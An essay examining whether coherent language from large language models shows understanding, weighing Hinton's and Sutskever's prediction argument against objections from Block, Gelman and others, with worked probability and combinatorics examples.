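# Is coherent language from large language models evidence of understanding?

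## Coherence, understanding and the two biases

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing and use them in products, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions, summarise documents and hold conversations. The text they produce is usually coherent, in that one sentence leads to the next, pronouns refer to things already mentioned, and conclusions fit the reasons given for them. When a person talks this way, listeners assume that the person understands the subject. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the same conclusion holds for a language model.

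Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss a sentence about somebody who tried to make mini lamps out of glow sticks and mason jars, but had to get larger jars because the (blank) were too big. When the experimental model Huginn-0125 runs for enough steps, it assigns a higher probability to "glow sticks" than to "jars", and so completes the sentence sensibly. A child who gave that answer would show she knew that a thing too big for a jar needs a bigger jar. The model's output matches the child's answer, but it is much less clear whether it is evidence of the same knowledge, or of any knowledge at all.

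### How a language model produces text

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are strings of characters that may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each of these into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode possible meanings of the token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the passage, the animal features may drop away. After the last layer,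 the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) that govern these operations. In the first phase, pretraining, the model's only task is to predict the next token in real text. It assigns a probability to each possible token and receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* = 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy, and Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the standard objective of pretraining as minimising it over a very large corpus. This objective has no separate term for truth or meaning, so whatever a pretrained model has picked up about jars, it picked up because that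 helped it predict the next token.

To write an answer, the software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random, with settings that control how predictable the draw is. One model can therefore give many different answers to the same question, and a single impressive or foolish answer is one sample from a distribution of possible answers. Lin lists confusing the sample with the distribution as a common error about these systems.

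After pretraining, a model continues documents, which is not quite the same as answering questions, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters judge the model's outputs, and training then makes the better-rated kind of output more probable. Developers of so-called reasoning models add another stage, which trains the model to generate intermediate steps before it answers. As Lin stresses, these stages change the same weights that hold whatever the model learned in pretraining, so they are not a filter on top of an unchanged predictor.

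The later stages of training matter to the dispute about understanding, because "it only predicts the next word" describes the training of a pretrained model better than that of a chatbot. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that the internal states of a pretrained model only have to help predict text, so a false picture of the world that predicted text well would not be defective. But human raters can reward truthfulness in later training. Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth can then become part of the standard for the model's internal states, and that a state must be subject to this standard to count as a belief. They make the substantial assumption, for the sake of argument, that these states represent the world at all.

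### What coherence is

*Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the textbook definition of coherence in linguistics, which is the relationship between sentences that distinguishes a real discourse from a random collection of sentences. Its example of incoherence is "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." If the second sentence instead said that John had to attend a conference, the two would be coherent, because the second would give a reason for the trip.

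Reasons are one source of local coherence, the kind that holds between neighbouring sentences. Another is a consistent focus on the same people, places or things. A passage that jumps from John to Jenny to the piano shop to the living room and back to Jenny is hard to follow even if every sentence concerns the same piano. A third is a shared topic, which shows in related vocabulary such as "house", "chimney" and "window". Global coherence comes from the structure of the whole text, such as the methods and results of a scientific article, the plot of a story, or the claim and supporting premises of a persuasive essay. A program could achieve topical coherence just by staying within the vocabulary of one topic, whereas producing an argument whose tenth step depends on its second is much harder. Anyone who cites coherence as a sign of understanding should therefore say which kind they mean.

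Grammatical fluency is one of three properties that are easy to confuse with coherence. Wang's (2020) lecture slides, *Discourse*, present grammaticality as what separates a well-structured sentence from a random string of words, and coherence as a proposed counterpart for passages of several sentences. The sentences about the train and the spinach are both grammatical.

Coherent text can be false. Jurafsky and Martin list the reader's favourite novel among their examples of discourse, and novels are mostly false. In the US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, AI-generated citations referred to cases that did not exist. An invented precedent can fit its paragraph perfectly, which is part of what makes it dangerous.

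Philosophers also use "coherence" for consistency among beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not, which violates a norm of coherence in this sense. Text can easily be coherent without expressing consistent beliefs. A chatbot may write a coherent essay for a thesis and then an equally coherent essay against it, which leaves open whether it holds any view on the matter. In what follows, "coherence" means the property of texts.

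Readers supply some of the coherence they find in a text. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a reader told about the traveller who likes spinach may look for a connection between the journey and the spinach, perhaps a spinach shortage in France. This habit works well between people because a speaker normally has a connection in mind. With machine text, a generous reader may fill in a missing connection and then credit the program with it.

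### What understanding might be

"Understanding" has no comparable textbook definition. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) start from the common idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, which would make understanding a matter of degree. They treat it as a relation between a system S and a target T, and ask anyone making a claim about machine understanding to specify both. S might be language models in general, one particular trained model, a model with access to the internet, or a model together with the person who writes its prompts. T might be English syntax, the meanings of words, or the behaviour of falling objects.

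In their central example, Chen and colleagues compare two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. The first, LOOK-UP, is a table of recorded observations that returns the correct distance for 83% of the inputs on a certain test. The second, EQUATION, computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air friction, so it can miss values that the table has right, and it is correct for only 76% of the inputs on the same test. They imagine two scientists who accept these facts but rank the systems differently. Dr Benchmark ranks LOOK-UP higher, holding that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode holds that test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because its internal structure captures something about how the distances come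 about.

More testing of the same sort would not settle their disagreement, because they differ over what understanding consists of. On *model-based* accounts, it consists of having the right representations, algorithms or other internal properties. EQUATION contains an explicit relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. A difficulty for these accounts is that a system might have the right internal structure but not use it. Few people would say that a student understands Newton's law of gravitation if she constantly misapplies it, even if a brain scan somehow showed that the law was encoded in her head.

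*Ability-based* accounts avoid this difficulty because they locate understanding in what a system can do, but they don't have to agree with Dr Benchmark. Suppose the table only has entries for whole seconds and somebody enters 2.5. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. An account based on performance on new cases can therefore rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP without examining how either system works. The problem for such an account is how to infer a general ability from observed successes. EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, but it is unclear whether that amounts to some understanding of falling objects or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

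Chen and colleagues propose two further requirements that can be added to either account. The first, *causal history*, is that the model or ability must have come about through the right kind of contact with the target. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient named Alex from many conversations. Conversations with a second patient, also called Alex, would have left the system in the same internal state, but that patient has never spoken to it. Anyone who says the system understands only the first Alex is relying on history, since nothing else differs. For language models, the question is whether text written by people who have handled jars and glow sticks gives a model enough contact with those objects.

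The second requirement is *experience*, because some understanding may depend on having felt something. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not felt love, not that she misunderstands the word. The requirement is plausible for grief and love but much less so for falling objects. It is also the hardest to apply to a machine, because there is no accepted way to measure experience.

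### Three claims about coherence

A coherent text is a piece of behaviour, so on a purely model-based account it can only be indirect evidence of understanding. On an ability-based account, the capacity to produce such texts may be part of the understanding itself. Partly for this reason, people who say that coherent language "shows" understanding can mean quite different things. They make at least three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

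One view is that coherence *constitutes* understanding. On this view, understanding language is the ability to produce it coherently across enough situations. The idea comes from Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is its use, which others have extended to the view that understanding a word is being able to use it appropriately. If this is right, then once a system's behaviour is rich enough, there is no further fact about whether it understands. Hardly anyone would apply the claim to a single answer.

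A different claim is that coherence *requires* understanding. On this view the two are distinct, but coherence does not occur without understanding. René Descartes held something close to this in the seventeenth century. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report his view that a machine might utter particular words in response to particular stimuli, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of circumstances that people can respond to. For Descartes such speech was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and he meant this test to exclude machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests he would have accepted that only thinking things can give a suitable answer to whatever anyone says to them. It also points out that, if this is so, such answers from something known to be a machine would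 be evidence that machines can think.

One clear counterexample would refute the "requires" claim, so philosophers have tried hard to imagine one. The most famous is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows written instructions to compose replies in a language he does not know.

The weakest claim is that coherence is *some evidence* of understanding, and it would survive such a counterexample. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio:

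LR = P(coherent text | the system understands) / P(coherent text | the system does not understand)

The odds that the system understands, given the text, equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 20% credence in understanding, which is odds of 1 to 4. A ratio of 10 raises the credence to about 71%, while a ratio of 1.2 raises it only to about 23%. The "requires" claim is the extreme case in which a system without understanding has zero probability of writing equally well. Short of that extreme, most of the disagreement is about how high that probability is. Among human speakers, such coherence without understanding is rare over a long conversation. How often it occurs in programs trained to predict human writing, and then trained again to please human raters, is disputed.

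Keeping the claims apart also eases an old dispute about the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator, using only text, tries to tell a machine from a person. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* describes two attitudes to the test that seem to contradict each other. Philosophers mostly regard it as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine really passed a full test, denying its intelligence would look like mere "orneriness". A person can hold both attitudes, because the first is about what logically guarantees intelligence and the second is about what it would be reasonable to conclude. Freire and colleagues read Turing as never having made success in the game logically sufficient for thought.

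### Performance, competence and the two biases

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish what a system does from what it is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and *competence* as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and an older version defines competence as internal knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf avoid that wording because a critic could object that only people have knowledge, which would rule out competence in machines before anyone had run an experiment.

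A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Panic is an auxiliary factor, something outside the ability being tested that makes the performance fail. The two falling-distance systems show a similar gap between performance and competence. LOOK-UP scores higher than EQUATION but cannot go beyond its entries, while EQUATION is always right under ideal conditions, which here means no air.

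There are two ways to misjudge a system from its behaviour, and the bias behind each has a name, though the names do not match the errors exactly. *Anthropomorphic bias* is the attribution of human qualities to a system without justification. Freire and colleagues define anthropomorphism more broadly, as treating a system as if it had human-like capacities, whether or not the evidence warrants it. On their definition, a person could anthropomorphise a machine and be right, so calling an attribution anthropomorphic does not show that it is mistaken. Only an unsupported attribution is a bias. They use a narrower term, "linguistic pareidolia", for cases where coherent or responsive language gives an impression of a mind that the evidence does not support, much as people see faces in clouds.

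*Anthropocentric bias* means treating humans as the standard for all systems without justification. Millière and Rathkopf focus mainly on the refusal to recognise a real competence because it differs from the human one, and they divide this refusal into several types. Lin treats over-attribution and under-attribution as mirror images. People who over-attribute take fluent style as proof of a human-like mind, while people who under-attribute take next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that nothing in the system counts as understanding.

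People are the only undisputed case in which language and understanding occur together, so neither side can simply ignore the human comparison. Relying on it requires a reason to think that whatever connects coherent speech to understanding in people also connects them in a program with a very different history. Without it, however, there is no agreed example on which to check a test of understanding, and it becomes doubtful what the word means. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human cognition is the only proper yardstick because it is the only undisputed case. They answer that research has to begin with the human comparison but should use human capacities as a first template for the search, not as conditions that every system must meet. This is sensible advice about where to start, but it leaves open how far a capacity may differ from the human one before "understanding"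 becomes the wrong word for it.

Critics can call both camps "anthropocentric" because of this same dependence on the human case. They can say that those who deny understanding judge models by a human standard, concluding that a model lacks the competence if it fails where a person would succeed or succeeds by a method no person uses. Their complaint about those who credit understanding is that they assume coherent speech goes with understanding everywhere because it does in people. This second complaint is often described as one about anthropomorphism. Both labels can fit the same mistake, since "anthropocentric" describes the standard a person reasoned from and "anthropomorphic" describes the conclusion. The research literature also uses the terms inconsistently. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) classes as anthropomorphic the assumption that researchers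 should evaluate models on benchmarks originally meant for humans. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, holding a model to such a benchmark without a reason would be anthropocentric.

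## The case that coherent language requires understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the view that a program cannot be really good at language without understanding it. He made the argument to *The New Yorker* in 2023, in reply to people who call chatbots glorified autocomplete. "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said," he said about predicting the next word, and he added, "That's the only way." He concluded that training a program to be really good at this task forces it to understand. The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes the argument in a blog post, *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*.

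In a comment on the post, Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter traces the idea to the 1970s or earlier, when researchers called language "AI-complete", meaning that nobody could solve it without solving the rest of artificial intelligence too. To take part in a conversation, a program has to keep track of who did what to whom and in what order, or it could not use pronouns properly. Hinton adds that programmers do not have to build in this ability, because training the program to predict will produce it. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright points out that language models begin training with nothing like a dictionary, yet end up with a system for representing what words mean.

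### The last page of a detective novel

The best illustration of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, who studied under Hinton and co-founded OpenAI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, interviewed him in March 2023, and NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the recording to the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4. In the transcript that Thompson (2023) published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody to name the criminal, and the task is to predict the next word, which is the name. Sutskever argued that as a program gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text increases. Huang added that the prediction would also take a fair amount of reasoning about the characters' intentions.

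Grammar shows that the next word is a name, and a list of the characters narrows it to a few, but choosing among them requires following the plot. Suppose there are eight suspects. Under the −log *p* rule used in pretraining, a model that assigns each of them a probability of 1/8 receives a penalty of about 2.1 on the culprit's name. A model that uses the plot to assign the culprit a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.1. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, this difference changes the average penalty by only 0.00002. A model can therefore predict well on average while missing the words that depend on the plot, so "really good" prediction has to mean something much more demanding than a good average.

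Writing coherently is also different from predicting accurately. Any of the eight names would complete the detective's sentence coherently, and a page of invented explanation could turn the wrong one into a decent ending. Hinton and Sutskever argue from accurate prediction, so applying their argument to coherent text assumes that a program that writes coherently must also predict very well. That assumption is reasonable for long texts, because a model writes by repeated prediction and one bad choice can spoil what follows, but it is doubtful for a single paragraph.

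Sutskever expects prediction to have this effect because, as he told Huang, text is "a projection of the world". People wrote it because of what they saw, wanted and did, so a program that learns the regularities of the text thoroughly enough also learns about whatever produced them. He thinks of this as compression. With logarithms to base 2, the pretraining penalty on a token is roughly the number of bits that a program needs to store it, so better prediction means a smaller file. He claims that really good compression must extract the hidden structure in the data. He put it more strongly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that led to that token.

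Sutskever gave Huang the example of colour. Models trained only on text can report that red is more similar to orange than to blue, despite never having received visual input. His explanation was that visual information leaks into text slowly, but models read enough text to pick it up. He estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, whereas a model can learn from trillions. This is decent evidence that text carries more information about the world than one might expect. It doesn't show that a model which has learned that red is similar to orange understands colour, and it won't persuade people who think that understanding colour requires having seen it.

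Sutskever makes a separate argument based on the resemblance between brains and artificial networks. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2023), he said that if artificial neurons are not very different from biological ones, then a large network that guesses the next word really well may not be so different from a person speaking. This argument relies directly on the comparison with humans, and critics dispute whether the resemblance is close enough.

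### How Hinton has restated the claim

Hinton has repeated his conclusion many times since 2023, but not always with the same reasoning. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, reports a conference talk in Las Vegas in which Hinton explained how autocomplete used to work. A program suggested "chips" after "fish and" because it had encountered "fish and chips" many times. Hinton said that language models instead convert words into features, let the features interact, and use the results to predict the features of the next word. "Lion" and "tiger", for instance, share features such as being large, carnivorous and feline. Hinton said of this whole process, "that is understanding".

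In the 2023 version of the argument, a program needs understanding to predict well, whereas in the 2024 version a certain kind of processing *is* understanding, which makes it a model-based account. Somebody who accepts the 2024 version can point to the processing directly, so they don't have to show that there is no other way to predict words. But the definition is broad. Hinton traced today's models back to one he built in 1985, which had around 1,000 weights and learned to predict the last word of three-word strings from about 100 examples. That model also assigned features to words and let the features interact, so it would have to count as understanding its three-word strings a little. Hinton would probably accept this, as he designed the model as a theory of how people learn what words mean. But the definition gives people who think understanding takes more than that no reason to change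 their minds.

In a telephone interview (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton said he hoped the prize would make him more credible when he says "these things really do understand what they're saying". He named the linguists who follow Noam Chomsky as the main opposition. According to Hinton, they think models do not process language in anything like the way people do. He answered that neural networks are much better at processing language than anything the Chomsky school has produced. A Chomskyan could accept this claim about performance and still deny that the networks work as people do.

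Critics also point to hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. Hinton replies that people do the same. According to Buntz, he cited John Dean, who testified in the Watergate investigation about meetings in the Oval Office without knowing that tapes existed. Hinton said that Dean described meetings that never took place but was telling the truth as he remembered it. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that he made the same argument at the Starmus festival in Tenerife in October 2026. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a few false statements show a model understands nothing, but it is not evidence that the model does understand, because a system without any understanding would also make things up.

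By June 2026 Hinton had gone further, saying in an interview described in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that he believes models are already conscious. The argument from prediction does not establish that models are conscious. Working out who committed a murder may require keeping track of motives and alibis, but it is hard to see why it would require feeling anything.

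### The premises

The 2023 argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Some language models are really good at predicting the next word, including in texts that they did not see in training.
2. In many texts the next word depends on what the text is about, as the culprit's name depends on the plot.
3. *The only way to be really good at predicting such words is to understand the text.* (This premise carries the weight.)
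4. Therefore these models understand the texts.

The claims about how well models predict and what texts are like are fairly easy to check, though people can argue about how good "really good" is. The claim that understanding is the only way to predict that well is harder to check. A commenter on Gelman's post asked how Hinton knows it, and pointed out that the argument can be reversed. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT does not understand can conclude from its very good predictions that understanding is *not* the only way. Both arguments are valid. The choice between them depends on whether there is an independent reason to believe that nothing else would work, and the obvious alternative to rule out is copying.

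### Too much text to store

A program that had memorised enough text could continue a new passage by finding an old one that began in the same way. It would resemble LOOK-UP, the table of recorded distances that contains no rule about falling objects. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues that language models do not have enough memory to work this way.

Søgaard compares the training of language models to the cloze test, in which students fill in a missing word. The educational psychologist Wilson Taylor introduced the test in 1953. Søgaard's example is a line from Shakespeare, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou". Some people know the sonnet well enough to add "viewest", and everyone else has to guess. Most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they usually have to guess too, and Søgaard holds that guessing what is missing from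 sonnets and physics textbooks requires semantics. For example, inferring that somebody who bought a car bought a vehicle requires having, in some form, the information that cars are vehicles.

A model may be far too small to store its training text. As a rough calculation, suppose it has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes in total, and trains on 15 trillion tokens averaging four bytes each, or 60 terabytes. The text is then 300 times the size of the model. Even if a very good compressor shrank the text to an eighth of its size, it would still be almost 40 times the size of the model.

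Søgaard explains how a program that only predicts words could arrive at semantics. Training starts from random weights, and the weights have an enormous number of possible settings. If some of these settings amount to semantic understanding, and a model that happens to reach one of them predicts better, there is no need to assume that models teach themselves meanings.

Søgaard uses "semantic understanding" here in a narrower sense than most people would. He means the ability to comprehend, and perhaps produce, text in its linguistic context, which doesn't include connecting the text to things outside it. He argues that models have a form of that connection too, but because their internal representations line up with representations of images and other languages, not because their memory is limited.

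The memory argument is a good one against wholesale copying, but it doesn't establish how sophisticated the alternative must be. A table could record, for every pair of adjacent words in a library, which words came next and how often. It can be much smaller than the library and can be used to guess the next word in passages the library doesn't contain, yet nobody would say that the table understands them. Its guesses are poor, but the example shows that limited memory only forces a system to generalise somehow. The argument still depends on the claim that generalising *really well* takes understanding.

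Søgaard describes two models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both correctly predict that "Benny slams the" will continue with "door", but one relies on an association between slamming and doors and the other on an association between Benny and doors. He uses the example against the theory that a model's words get their meaning purely from its causal history, but it also shows that a correct prediction does not reveal which association a model used. A defender of Hinton can answer that the second model will fail when Benny slams a book or somebody else slams a door, and that a model that predicts well across billions of sentences cannot have many such associations. That is probably true of associations as silly as the one between Benny and doors. It is less clear for associations that fail only in unusual cases, because those would add little to a model's training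 error.

### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block described a perfect copier in a thought experiment in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation of a certain length, say an hour, and store them all in a machine. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as the programmers could, but Block held that it has no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up lines that intelligent people wrote.

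If Block is right, behaviour alone can never guarantee understanding. Coherence then does not constitute understanding, nor does it logically require it. But Hinton was talking about programs that people can train, and for these the length of the list matters.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 20 words is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

which is about as many as common estimates give for the atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are nonsense that the machine would not need. Suppose, then, that only ten words could sensibly follow at each point. There would still be 10²⁰ strings of 20 words. For 200 words, which a person can say in under two minutes, there would be 10²⁰⁰.

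No computer could hold such a list, so no real system converses the way Block described. When a language model responds sensibly to a long and unusual conversation, it must be computing its response from something much smaller than that list. Stored answers can still explain some of its responses. Thousands of web pages give the capital of France, for example, so a good answer to a common question like that is weak evidence of anything beyond memory.

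The arithmetic doesn't show that only a system with understanding could be compact enough. It rules out Block's machine, which is an extremely inefficient way to hold a conversation, but leaves open more efficient ways, including ones that nobody would call understanding. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, and the arithmetic gives no reason to reject that. If anything, it makes the internal processing of real models more interesting, since that processing can't be mere retrieval.

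### New combinations of skills

A program might also copy by stitching together phrases from different sources. In his Las Vegas talk, Hinton called the idea that language models store text and "pastiche" it together "nonsense". The computer scientists Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal have tried to give a more careful answer.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) describes a diagram with skills, such as using a metaphor or reasoning about physical objects, on one side and pieces of text on the other. Lines join each text to the skills a reader needs to understand it, and the theory assumes that these skills are combined at random. It also assumes that how well a model predicts a text tracks how well it would answer questions about that text. Larger models have a lower average penalty for their predictions, so on this assumption they comprehend more texts. Because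 each text requires several skills at once, they also handle more combinations of skills. Using the mathematics of random graphs, the paper calculates that a model ten times larger can combine roughly twice as many skills with the same success.

This is an attractive explanation of how a model could become competent at combinations it never encountered. But it has an obvious weakness as a defence of Hinton, because it assumes that a model that predicts well will also answer questions about the text well, which is close to the premise critics dispute. Someone who thinks a model could predict well by shallow means will expect it to answer many comprehension questions the same way.

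Arora and Goyal then helped to turn the theory into a test. Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, pick a few skills and a topic at random and ask a model for a short piece of text about the topic that uses all of the skills. A prompt of this kind might ask for three sentences about gardening that include a metaphor, a self-serving excuse and an inference about cause and effect. The number of possible prompts grows very quickly. With 100 skills there are

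100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

sets of five, and combining each of them with one of 100 topics gives about 7.5 billion prompts. Yu and colleagues argue that most such combinations are unlikely to have appeared in training, so a model that usually succeeds cannot be copying the result. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which they took as a sign that it was combining skills in new ways.

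The figure of 7.5 billion does not establish this by itself, because the training text for large models contains many more sentences than that. The rarity of the skills also matters. Suppose the training text contains 100 billion three-sentence passages, and each skill and each topic appears independently in 1% of them. A particular combination of five skills and a topic then appears in one passage out of 10¹², so the expected number of examples in the text is 0.1, and more than nine in ten combinations would never have appeared. But if each skill appears in 5% of passages, the expected number is about 300, and nearly every combination could have appeared many times. The inference is therefore good only when the skills are rare.

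Real skills are not independent either, since some, such as sarcasm and exaggeration, naturally go together. Yu and colleagues also mostly used language models to grade the text, with some checks by people. A grading model might make the same mistake about what a metaphor is as the model that wrote the text.

Even with these reservations, *Skill-Mix* is better evidence than a conversation about familiar subjects, because the examiner chooses the combination of skills at random and a good answer has to be written for that combination. On an ability-based account of understanding, using a metaphor correctly in a setting where nobody has used it before is part of understanding metaphor. A critic can still say that the model has learned flexible templates, such as comparing any activity to a voyage, and fills them in with words from the topic, which might not be understanding even though it goes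 beyond copying.

### The Whole Hog thesis

*Going Whole Hog* (2025), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, is the fullest philosophical defence of the view that models understand. They argue that systems like ChatGPT literally have understanding, beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions. They leave consciousness aside.

Cappelen and Dever start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than with a theory of the mind that models must satisfy. They defend these observations against the charge that they are only metaphors. They also reject arguments of the form "it is just a next-word predictor, so it cannot understand", because a low-level description of a system does not settle what is true of it at a higher level. A similar argument would show that people cannot understand anything, since brains are just cells that exchange signals.

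Cappelen and Dever then rely on connections between mental capacities. Answering a question suggests knowing the answer, knowing something implies believing it, and acting implies having intentions. These connections can have exceptions, because Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour as evidence of a mind rather than as its definition. This makes their case stronger than Hinton's in one respect. If somebody found a way to predict words very well without understanding, Hinton's argument would fail, but Cappelen and Dever could still say that understanding best explains everything ChatGPT does.

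The difficulty is that "answering questions" in the first step has two senses. In the weak sense, LOOK-UP answers questions, since someone can enter three seconds and get back a distance, but nobody would infer that the table knows anything about falling. In the strong sense, answering a question includes having understood it. ChatGPT clearly answers questions in the weak sense, but very little follows from this. If it answers them in the strong sense, then it does understand, but critics deny that it does, so the argument can't treat this as an uncontroversial observation.

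Cappelen and Dever would do best to say that ChatGPT does far more than answer in the weak sense. It can rephrase an answer, respond to a follow-up question, or apply the same point to a case the user has just invented, none of which the table can do. It is hard to insist that "answering" is a metaphor after watching such an exchange. But the conclusion now rests on the range of ChatGPT's behaviour, which again raises the question of whether something other than understanding could produce that range.

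### Is understanding the only way?

Gelman replies to Hinton that people often speak coherently without understanding. In research meetings, he writes, somebody describes a problem, it reminds him of something he has thought about before, and he says that. He compares himself to a list of frequently asked questions that automatically finds the relevant entry. At a colloquium in his university's political science department, most of his answers were stories that the questions reminded him of. What he says on these occasions is fluent and often useful, but he describes the thinking behind it as shallow and associative.

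Every so often Gelman reaches a sticking point or has a new idea, and has to stop and work through the logic. He compares this to running, which takes concentration, whereas he can jog with his mind on other things. He thinks Hinton is mistaken about people, not chatbots. Somebody who always concentrates may not notice that fluent talk can come from association alone, and may then credit a chatbot with something it isn't doing. Gelman does not argue that AI can't think.

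A teacher who commented on the post gave a less flattering example. Some students had always handed in essays with perfect formatting and references in the right places but no substance, which were essentially copies of the sample papers. Chatbot writing reminded the teacher of these essays. This is an anecdote, but most people who have marked essays will recognise it.

Gelman's talk may still have required understanding. He could free-associate usefully about statistics because he had spent decades doing it. Carpenter makes this point in his comment, using the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that people first work through chains of logic and later compress them into quick associations. Gelman's associations would then be the product of earlier understanding. Gelman's examples show that a person can speak coherently without reasoning carefully *at the time*, but they don't show that somebody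 who had never understood the subject could do so.

It is also uncertain whether shallow and careful thinking are different processes. Gelman's evidence is mainly that they feel different, and another commenter objected that this does not show they differ in kind. Gelman himself says he understands "on a shallow level" while doing his version of autocomplete. If understanding comes in degrees, Hinton could accept this and say that models understand at least shallowly.

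But this would weaken the claim considerably. The detective novel was meant to show that good prediction requires following the plot, and shallow association probably could not do that. It might still guess the culprit more often than chance. Detective novelists like to surprise their readers, so a program could lower the odds of the most suspicious character without following any clues. For a famous novel, it could rely on reviews that reveal the ending. In a fair version of the example, the program would have to identify the culprit in many unpublished novels by writers who do not follow the usual conventions.

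Sutskever has since stressed how much good performance can mislead. He said in Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In one of his examples, reported by the technology outlet CTech, a model fixes a bug in a program but introduces another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He partly blamed training that companies design around tests, and compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at nothing else. These remarks are compatible with his claim that predicting text well requires some understanding of the world, but they imply that a high score on one kind of task, or a fluent answer to one kind of question, may reflect narrow practice.

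The points about memory, size and new combinations show that copying cannot be the general explanation of what language models write. This does not prove understanding, because a system could write without copying and still rely on shallow association. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how often shallow association would produce the same text. Suppose that a system with understanding would succeed at writing a certain kind of passage 90% of the time. If shallow association would succeed 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, which raises a 20% credence in understanding to only 27%. If the passage depends on a long chain of reasoning and shallow association would succeed only 5% of the time, the ratio is 18 and the credence rises to 82%. Nobody has derived these rates from theory. Estimating them requires tasks on which a system that relies on shallow association would answer differently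 from one that understands.

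## The objection that the argument generalises from human speakers

Inferring understanding from coherent speech is reliable when the speaker is a person. If a woman explains how a bicycle pump works, answers follow-up questions and corrects a friend's mistake about the valve, her listeners conclude that she understands bicycle pumps, and they are nearly always right. Critics of the argument from coherence accept this, but say the inference works because of certain facts about people that may not hold for a program trained to reproduce human text.

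When people infer understanding from coherent language, they rely partly on the speaker and listener being alike inside. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, imagines Alisha messaging Bowen that she is unhappy. When he asks why she isn't happy, she doesn't need to examine his internal representations to check that he understood, because she assumes they resemble hers. That assumption was safe while only people could answer so reliably, but Moore argues that nobody can make it about a language model.

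People who don't understand a subject also have little they can repeat about it. Someone who knows nothing about pumps has perhaps heard a few dozen sentences about them, and will run out of things to say after a question or two. A language model may have trained on thousands of explanations by people who understood pumps. If it can recombine these well enough, it may keep sounding right long after that person would have given up.

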